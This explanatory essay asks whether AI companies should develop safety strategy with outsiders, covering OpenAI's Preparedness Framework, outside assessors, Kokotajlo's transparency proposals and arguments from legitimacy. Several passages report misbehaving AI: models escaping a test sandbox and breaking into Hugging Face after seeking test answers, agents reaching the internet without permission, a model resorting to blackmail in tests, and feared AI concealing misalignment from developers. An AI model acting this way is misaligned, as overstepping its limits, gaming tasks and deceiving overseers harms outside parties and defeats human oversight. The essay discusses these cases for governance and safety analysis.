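# Should AI companies develop their safety strategy in open dialogue with outsiders? The arguments, and how companies engage their critics

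## What a safety strategy contains and how outsiders can take part in it

A safety strategy is an AI developer's overall plan for avoiding severe harm from its systems. It includes the company's goals, its assumptions about how the technology will develop, its rules for when to stop, and the research it is relying on. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models. Their staff and executives decide most of the strategy. Some researchers and campaigners think outsiders should have a role in it, but people disagree about which outsiders, at what stage, and how large a role.

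Companies usually publish one part of their strategy, the safety framework, which is a policy that ties levels of AI capability to the safeguards the company requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, dates back to September 2023. Other companies followed, and the format is now fairly standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose policies contain capability thresholds.

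### The parts of a strategy, in one company's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it contains most of the parts of a safety strategy, and events in 2026 put several of them to use.

It aims only to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Other policies deal with smaller harms.

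Much of a safety strategy depends on its assumptions, which are easy to skim past. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that even its best models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but it expected that to change soon. It held that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. It also said it may relax its own requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, provided that it publicly admits doing so, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Someone who thinks that dangerous capabilities shouldn't exist yet will reject these assumptions, whatever thresholds the plan sets.

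The thresholds cover three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). OpenAI sets them for a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Each area has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of risk, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. In self-improvement, one way a model can reach Critical is by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

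These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for defence or science as well as to cause serious harm. A model that finds software flaws can help someone repair the software or attack it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also calls the tracked areas dual-use, and adds that some of the largest benefits of AI should come from them.

The framework also sets stopping rules. OpenAI may build a High model but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI both writes that standard and decides when it has met it. The standard did not yet exist in the 2025 text, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

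Test results determine which rule applies. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests before release, and the results go into a "Capabilities Report". If these are unclear, OpenAI can order a deeper study with human experts or laboratory work. The company tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a dangerous request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of them. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

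OpenAI's safeguards address harm from two sources, malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The company guards against malicious users through refusals, monitoring, and allowing access only to people it trusts. It guards against misaligned models by training them, overseeing their actions, and limiting what they can access. A separate set of security measures, such as strict access limits and outside audits, protects the model and the company's own systems from theft and intrusion.

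At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, including how much leftover risk to accept. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and can act without it. Outsiders are involved only conditionally. OpenAI will have third parties test a model if it deems that the release warrants it and suitable testers are available, and the advisory group "may opt" to ask for independent expert opinion.

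A framework is only part of a strategy. OpenAI's describes what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold, but not how fast the company plans to approach that threshold or which research it is relying on to make the next model safe.

It is also less specific than a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to being one. It breaks the danger from misaligned models into numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and it ends that part with ways the argument could fail. OpenAI moved in the same direction in the autumn with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which announces safety cases and requires a safety review each time a model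 advances, from research to use by staff and from there to release. Any patient outsider can criticise a framework, but criticising a safety case properly requires access to the underlying evidence.

### Five forms of involvement

Outsiders can come in at several points. In rising order of influence:

1. Publication. The company releases its plan and outsiders make of it what they like. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.
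2. Invited comment. Someone with a decision to make asks for views, and anyone may answer. The example here is a government's: in 2024 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, requested comment on dual-use models whose inner parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI (2024) was one of the respondents.
3. Private comment on drafts. The company shows unfinished plans to chosen people in confidence. An advisory council that OpenAI announced is a near relative: its members advise on where useful capability ends and potential misuse begins, starting with cybersecurity, and the company feeds their advice into its tests and safeguards.
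4. Contracted review. Under an agreement with the company, an outside organisation examines models or safety claims. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed such agreements with four organisations, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
5. A share in the decision. Someone outside the company's management must agree before it can act. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that approved either company's release of any model above a certain capability threshold. At Anthropic, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has since April 2026 had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers.

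Neither of these arrangements for sharing a decision gave a vote to an independent researcher, a campaign group or a member of the public. Microsoft was OpenAI's business partner, and the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance structure.

Consultation, in the strict sense, means asking outsiders for their views before a decision is final, in a way that could change it. Publishing a finished plan, even a frank one, doesn't count. A contracted review counts only if the reviewers report before the decision is final, though findings that arrive after a release may still improve the next decision.

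Outsiders can also have wide access to a company without any say in its decisions. A third-party assessor is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. An embedded assessor is one whose staff work inside the company for a period with access to internal systems. OpenAI's November agreements provide for embedded assessors. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, has a team of six working at the company for four months, and thezvi quotes terms under which assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more access than Microsoft needed to cast a vote, but the assessors have no vote. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that even the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had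 committed to in September.

Redaction, the removal of passages from a report before publication, can limit what assessors tell the public. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information in Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Some redactions guard against an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, an accurate account of how a model broke into a well-defended system could help another attacker. Other redactions protect trade secrets. In its framework, OpenAI reserves the right to redact its own disclosures for either reason, and readers usually cannot tell which one applied.

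### Consulting on behaviour and consulting on strategy

A company can ask the public how its model should behave, for example whether a chatbot should help write political propaganda or when it should refuse a medical question. OpenAI keeps rules of this sort in a document called the Model Spec. In 2025, it moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and into the Model Spec and its usage policies.

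Strategy concerns whether to build a system at all, when, and how fast. Examples include whether OpenAI should train a larger model this month or wait for better containment, and whether it should use extra computing power, roughly 20% by its August 2026 estimate, to monitor its models at work. Consulting the public on how models should behave doesn't answer these questions. A model can follow rules that the public helped to write even if the public would have voted to postpone the training run that produced it.

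Behaviour is easier to consult on than pacing. People can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, whereas judging pacing depends on unpublished test results and guesses about competitors. This makes it hard to consult widely on strategy, but it doesn't settle who ought to have a say, since most of the people who would suffer from a severe accident will never see the test results either. Even the joint board with Microsoft, which ruled on releases, had no authority over whether to train a model of a given size.

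### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them with reduced safeguards, its practice when measuring full capability, in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped after copies of a research model, working as agents (systems that take many actions in a row on their own), got stuck on test problems and looked for the answers elsewhere. From 10 July, without human direction, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had never meant to release the model chiefly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's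 most powerful public model at the time, also took part.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models were behind the break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize the significance of this. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if the company had been running it on these tests. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a separate investigation.

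In July, a model that was never going to be released harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Before then, it was possible to think of a company's internal testing as its own affair, with the public's interest beginning at release.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons were the incident and Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and added, "We intend to involve external organizations", but it did not name them or say whether they would see a draft.

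The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI itself decided whether Astra met the threshold, when to pause and when to restart, all within about a month. It may have been right each time. But this was the first real use of the framework's most serious category, and the public learned of the main steps after the company had taken them.

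OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after an agent system in training got onto the web and reached another company's chatbot, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training resumed on 1 October, this time with no connection to the live internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that his company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

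### Who the outsiders are

"External organizations" could mean almost anyone. Those with a claim to be heard are people not employed by the developer who have a stake or expertise: independent safety researchers, academics, civil society groups and the general public. The reactions to the July incident that Common Dreams collected show how widely their aims differ.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that AI safety would be solved in the open, "with broad access to AI for every defender". His company was the injured party, but its business is also built on openly available AI. David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable and wants to end the race to build powerful AI systems, did not praise OpenAI's candour. He said, "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk." Krueger's position is nearly incompatible with broad access to powerful models.

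Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the talk of models "going rogue". Khlaaf argued that a badly specified reward had produced a bad result on a task OpenAI had set, so the incident was more about engineering and accountability than about machines escaping control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wanted the government to see what companies are building, because it cannot count on them to volunteer the information. Ricky Ho, a fund manager, said clear federal rules might make it easier for companies to invest aggressively.

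Independent safety researchers tend to ask specifically for access. According to Mother Jones, METR thinks outside experimenters should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The role of academics and the wider public is less clear. OpenAI says it takes feedback from academic researchers, among others, into account "where appropriate", while the framework mentions the public mainly as an audience for its disclosures. A company can involve outsiders by picking four research groups to work in its offices and still not hear from most of the people in this list.

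## The argument for publishing safety plans and debating them openly

Publishing a safety plan is the easiest way for a company to involve outsiders, because it doesn't have to give them a vote or access to its offices. Supporters of publishing think that writing a plan for critics to read makes it better, and that a company that keeps its plan private will miss mistakes outsiders would catch.

### The 2022 challenge to write a plan down

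In December 2022 Rob Bensinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares praised OpenAI for publishing its plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the plan was wrong, and the MIRI staff objected that those systems would themselves be relatively unaligned. But they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had made it public, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

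Much of their argument is about how writing a plan helps the people who write it. They have to put their crucial assumptions in one place, where they can notice conflicts between them. When new evidence changes a belief, they can look up which parts of the plan depended on it. A private memo would also do this, but Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan at all, secret or otherwise. The three hoped they were wrong, and they had not shown the companies a draft. Soares guessed that individuals at both companies had pieces of plans that the organization had never agreed on.

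Publishing a plan also lets researchers debate it and compare it with others, and companies then compete, in a sense, to have the sanest one. The MIRI staff let companies keep sensitive parts vague, such as insights that would help others build more capable AI, or odd but good ideas that would put people off if explained badly. But they wouldn't accept a plan simply to build very powerful AI and be conscientious about it. When a reader asked for MIRI's own plan, Bensinger's colleagues had none for solving alignment. MIRI argued that it wasn't building frontier systems, and that the duty to have a plan falls on those who are. OpenAI's alignment team welcomed the criticism and wrote a longer defence.

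### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

The MIRI challenge would apply to any risky project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, made a more specific case in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

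He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train such a system this decade, and that by default it will keep the system secret for some months. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. With AGI, leaders would want to wait longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Secrecy would also be easier, since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

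That leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the newest systems can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few officials close to the US president would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. In Kokotajlo's examples, this second group hears that the system behaves well but might be pretending, and that a redesign might let staff follow its reasoning but would take time and money, weaken the system and perhaps not work. The officials could call in outside experts, but he expects them to call in few because each might leak information.

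These people would also be judging their own earlier decisions. They would have a motive to believe that they hadn't taken huge risks and that the techniques they had approved were sound, and an AI pretending to be aligned would make this easier to believe. Engineers in other fields can recover from such optimism. When SpaceX's rockets blow up despite detailed simulations, its engineers find the fault and try again. But Kokotajlo expects some alignment failures to produce a system that tries to stop its developers from noticing or fixing the problem, and one such failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He concludes that the most likely outcome of secret development is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

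The forecast depends on a chain of guesses, and Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in it. The point about motive requires far fewer assumptions. It already applied when OpenAI ruled on Astra and its own safeguards, without any AGI involved.

His proposals, which he'd like to see as company promises backed by regulation, are specific:

- Chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
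- Once a company's models pass a set score on agreed tests, it keeps a public leaderboard of its best internal results.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company is still using internally, to attack it and to do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites public comment. It encourages its own staff to post their views of it, including critical ones, without having them vetted first.

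The provision about staff matters because employees are the only critics who already have the context. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had earlier called for more disclosure in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), arguing that the public can't deliberate about regulation if even experts don't know what companies are building.

Kokotajlo claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to safety cases and to the search for misalignment. He concedes that the same few biased people would still make the decisions, though they would hear a wider range of views. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* disputed another of his hopes, that openness would help stop a small group from gaining extreme power. The commenter argued that whoever sets the AI's goals holds the power, and that if the developers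 tried to let the public choose those goals, the government would subvert the process or the process would produce something close to random. This objection seems a serious problem for openness as a check on power, but it doesn't challenge the claim that more readers find more mistakes.

### Why he no longer thinks openness worsens a race

Kokotajlo used to think openness would set off an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He changed his mind largely because he came to believe the race was happening anyway. If rivals are already going about as fast as they can, news of a milestone won't speed them up much. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does, and points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress.

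He had also been treating openness as a choice between total secrecy and releasing a model's code and weights (the learned numbers that make it work). He now wants something in between, where scientists can study the latest models and challenge the safety case but terrorists can't get the weights. And he no longer trusts the idea that good people should get to AGI first, because he thinks even they would be tempted to abuse that much power.

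A commenter on the essay replied that the rivals include other American companies as well as China. These companies probably spy on each other less well than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they have more to learn from disclosures. Published internal test scores could show them which research direction works and help them raise money to follow it. Another commenter answered that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, and that a company's lead helps safety only if the company would use it for safety. Neither commenter estimated how much disclosure would speed up rivals, which the disagreement depends on, and formal models of races can't provide that estimate either.

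In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team went further with *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments of every frontier project. The weights would stay locked in guarded data centres, where anyone could pay to run experiments with the same access as a company's own researchers. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo said this would improve safety research and make it easier for others to see unsafe practices.

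The team guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak to covert projects this way, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary and auditors sent out redacted reports, and 14% under the tightest security. The team accepts the greater leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and it thinks regulators will do better if they can draw on experts who don't work for the companies.

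Total transparency might even slow a race. Today's models do much of their reasoning in readable text, which helps people monitor them. A company might gain an edge from a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, so each has a reason to try it before a rival does. That edge would disappear if every company could copy the result at once. But this only works if all the companies open up together, and the team's proposal is part of a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. A company that published all its algorithms alone would give away its advantage without changing its rivals' incentives.

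### How many flaws more readers would find

Suppose each reviewer of a safety plan has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, and reviewers work independently. The chance that $n$ reviewers all miss it is $0.95^n$. If 30% of flaws are invisible without internal data, outside reviewers miss a fraction $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.95^n$, which never falls below 30% however many reviewers there are. The 5% and 30% figures are illustrative.

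| Who reviews the plan | Share of flaws that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| 20 people who can see everything | 36% |
| 200 people who can see everything | less than 0.01% |
| 200 outsiders without internal data | 30% |
| 20 insiders with the data and 200 outsiders without it | 11% |

The last row is the relevant one for a company with a small safety team. Outsiders who see only the published plan still cut the share of missed flaws from 36% to 11%, and nearly all the flaws still missed are in the part they can't see. To find those, the company has to show its data to more people.

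Kokotajlo's point about motive also applies here. If wanting the system to be safe lowers each insider's chance of finding a flaw from 5% to 2%, twenty insiders working without outsiders would miss 67% of flaws instead of 36%.

Limits on what reviewers can see have caused problems in practice, according to a METR employee's account in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). The employee had led work on a report about the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish bore on misalignment. It couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding a problem it hadn't already thought of. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked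 doors. For months, while companies decided on redactions, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the answers. When more peers could see the material, they raised new considerations. This is one person's account, but it supports both halves of the calculation, because additional readers noticed more but could not make up for the questions METR wasn't able to ask.

Publishing the details of a safety test can also help outsiders spot its flaws. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) quotes an independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's published tests of whether its o1-preview model could help with biological weapons. The analyst couldn't tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Transformer also suggests that outside experts might have caught a problem that OpenAI's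 tests missed, an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. This is weaker evidence, since nobody knows whether they would have caught it.

### Where more critics don't help

The calculation assumes that reviewers err independently, and they don't. If 200 reviewers hold only 20 independent opinions between them, they miss 36% of flaws, the same as 20 people. One reader who took up the MIRI challenge spent about two hours on OpenAI's plan, listed 13 points and then tried to trace the source of each. Three seemed original, three were more or less copied from MIRI's arguments, and the reader couldn't tell where the other seven came from. Bensinger and colleagues had anticipated this and asked readers to write down their own thoughts before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs.

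Séb Krier, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan who once worked for the UK government, thinks the whole AI safety field suffers from a "monoculture". Soares expects that even humans working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. Openness lets in people a company would never have thought to invite, but those who volunteer to read a long safety case are likely to come from the same few communities. A company that wants critics who don't all make the same mistakes will have to look outside those communities.

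Another concern is the quality of the comments. Most people who discuss a plan won't have read it, as the blogger Zvi observed of the AI Futures Project's proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). They reduce it to a few sentences, such as "slow everything down". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), Kokotajlo's team objected that Krier had quoted it out of context and criticized it for wanting to nationalize AI companies, which it had not proposed. Yet in the same reply the team admitted that it didn't love its own idea of a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier had called absurd, and that it wished it had kept its predictions more separate from its recommendations. Even a critic the team considered careless had found two weaknesses. But finding the useful criticism takes work. If 200 reviewers each raise ten mistaken objections, somebody has to read through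 those 2,000 to find the good ones.

Some critics go wrong because they lack context. The reader with 13 points couldn't tell whether OpenAI's leadership had endorsed the 2022 plan or only its alignment team had, and so had to guess before criticizing it. A company can prevent this by saying in one sentence who endorsed the plan. For other context, critics need access to models, and *Model access for third-parties* (2026) warns that the gap between what employees and outsiders can use may grow. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would narrow that gap. They could test how a model behaves, though this access wouldn't show them how the company had trained it.

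Advocates of openness should worry most that companies will write their plans to please readers. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) argues that staff who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons why the model is safe. The company will want the document to make it look good, and will probably go ahead even if the case is weak. Redwood prefers a risk report that gathers evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody can rule out. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report and any redactions.

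Redwood also gives the best objection to its own proposal, which is that developers should carry the burden of proof and can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. If the public hears that a company can't show its model is safe, that sounds like a reason to pause, whereas "no compelling evidence of risk" sounds like permission to continue. Redwood agrees about the burden of proof but expects that companies would respond with bad safety cases, and that pointing this out wouldn't be enough to trigger strong action. It is willing to include a safety case in the risk report, with criticism attached. That seems better, because the company still has to argue that its model is safe and readers get the evidence they need to challenge that argument.

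A different format doesn't help if a company never does the embarrassing research. Kokotajlo's team admits that total transparency could encourage "safety theater", in which companies avoid studies of misbehaviour because they couldn't hide the results. Criticism of one company might also make others less open. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in tests, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid a similar backlash. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document, and Google had published a thin one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Critics can reduce this incentive to disclose less by putting the same question to the companies that have said nothing.

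### Kantrowitz and the errors that powerful people cherish

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that secrecy did much of its damage after somebody had noticed a mistake, by making it harder to correct. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, opponents attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals. Inside a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight conducted in scientific jargon, and the more powerful side wins. On this view, Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would be useful even if they found nothing new, because an employee who had lost an argument inside the company could point to outsiders who agreed.

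Kantrowitz was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, and his claim was about whole societies. He defined openness as public access to the information people need to make public decisions. He granted that openness also helps adversaries, but thought that a democracy gains more than they do. He took the idea from Niels Bohr, who near the end of the Second World War urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss the atomic bomb openly with other powers, including the Soviet Union, hoping to prevent an arms race. Both leaders refused. Kantrowitz relied mostly on historical evidence that technology had advanced fastest in the most open countries. He also thought that secrecy breeds corruption. A 1982 order by President Reagan forbade officials to classify information in order to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read this as a list of ways people abuse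 secrecy.

Kantrowitz used cryptography as an example. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes, partly because it might reveal to other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that Inman was in effect admitting that a handful of mathematicians working in the open could find what a foreign government's best secret effort would miss. America's secret effort might miss things too. Kantrowitz proposed open research programmes kept separate from the secret ones. For missile defence, the government would keep the design of a decoy warhead secret and publish the science of telling decoys from warheads. The MIRI staff's blurred plan similarly withholds the dangerous detail and shows the reasoning.

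Kantrowitz also proposed a way to deal with the flood of poor comment. In his "Science Court", experts on opposite sides would cross-examine each other in public, on technical facts only. Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* describes a 1985 test of the idea at Dartmouth, where four scientists who disagreed about missile defence found they agreed on a surprising amount and narrowed the rest to specific questions. The idea never caught on. Critics said that people often disagree about values, and that cross-examination can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

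In *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Will Bradshaw found Kantrowitz's case for openness attractive but noted that Kantrowitz gives few examples and fewer sources. Private companies also routinely develop products in secret, and they don't seem to fail the way secret government projects supposedly do. That objection applies directly to AI developers, since they are private companies.

Greg Lewis replied to Bradshaw with counterexamples. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes, years before academics did. Early nuclear physicists kept some findings secret, which may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. Al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. Lewis would share each piece of information with whoever will use it well, which often, but not always, means publishing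 it.

Bradshaw and Lewis agreed that the answer depends on whether the harm from secrecy grows with time. Kantrowitz thought it does. He accepted that secrecy can work briefly in an emergency, when a new organization recruits people who still have the habits of open science, but he thought the organization would deteriorate later. Lewis doubted this, since the NSA and the big defence contractors didn't look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, though he admitted that other causes, such as bigger budgets, could have hidden a decline.

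This makes it harder to use Kantrowitz's argument against a secret AGI project. The project Kokotajlo fears would last months, and many of its staff would come from a research culture that used to publish freely, so it resembles the emergency in which Kantrowitz thought secrecy could succeed. Slow corruption might not have time to spread. But cherished errors don't need time to develop, since a chief executive who has told investors and the president that the next model is safe already has one.

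## The argument for giving the public a say, and what public consultations have changed

The arguments from Bensinger, Kokotajlo and Kantrowitz are about finding and correcting mistakes, so they would have little force against a company that never made any. The argument from legitimacy would still apply, because it is about who is entitled to decide. Its supporters think people exposed to a severe risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it, however good the experts are. A surgeon who is sure an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent.

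### Consent, democracy and unchecked power

A surgeon has to ask permission to operate because patients have a right to consent. On this view, someone who puts other people in serious danger without their agreement wrongs them, even if nobody gets hurt. But a patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having one, while a dangerous model would also endanger people who hadn't agreed to it. If everyone had to agree, one refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would keep airlines from flying over houses. Defenders of consent therefore have to accept a collective form of it, such as the agreement of a large majority, which makes their argument one about democracy.

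In the democratic version, everyone bound by a decision should have an equal say in it and get reasons for it that they can assess. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares ways to govern AI, defines legitimacy by whether people get such reasons. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's related idea that people who disagree about the right principles may still accept the result of a fair process. Under the democratic version, someone who loses a fair vote has no grounds for complaint, even though they never consented.

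Another version of the argument comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as nobody having unchecked power over you. Rost says this requires that no one have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and that those people have a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions. A company can behave well and still fail this test. OpenAI may have been right about Astra's safeguards, but Pettit would ask who could have overruled it. A regulator with the power to stop the release would help, but a public survey that the company was free to ignore would not.

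Rost rated six arrangements, ranging from software that helps US judges sentence offenders to the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies, on these two conditions and four others. Legitimacy and freedom from unchecked power came under strain more consistently than conditions such as an arrangement's ability to keep working under stress. Defendants, for example, can't inspect the sentencing software or contest its inputs. The ratings are one analyst's judgment. Rost also admits that the most capable systems in the sample have some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether powerful AI or bad design causes the strain.

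### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the systems controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, once a strategist for Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right. The institute's own count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed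 the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the signatories would keep the prohibition until there was public buy-in as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". "Buy-in" sounds weaker than "consent", and the signatories define neither. They don't specify whether a poll, a referendum or a law would demonstrate public support, which countries it would have to come from, or how large a majority would be needed.

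Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the organisers in which 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. This suggests that few people want companies to continue as they are, although a poll by a neutral organisation would be more convincing. The poll is weaker evidence that people want a say, because someone who cared only about safety could have agreed with the whole Statement.

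### What OpenAI concedes

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI wrote that the governance of the most powerful systems, and decisions about deploying them, "must have strong public oversight". Its leaders wanted people to set the limits and default behaviour of AI democratically. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs*.

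By autumn 2026 the concessions explicitly covered strategy. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks and said he wanted democratically accountable standards to replace this "private governance". On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. According to Business Today, OpenAI wrote that whether and how to proceed with it must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

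Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went furthest on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and described how far it should go as a question "that society must answer". Altman added on X that "soon society will have to decide", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

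Neither of them explained how society would give its answer, or whether OpenAI would wait for it. They proposed measuring the limits with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They also proposed that companies must show they can still monitor their models before passing the first limit. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

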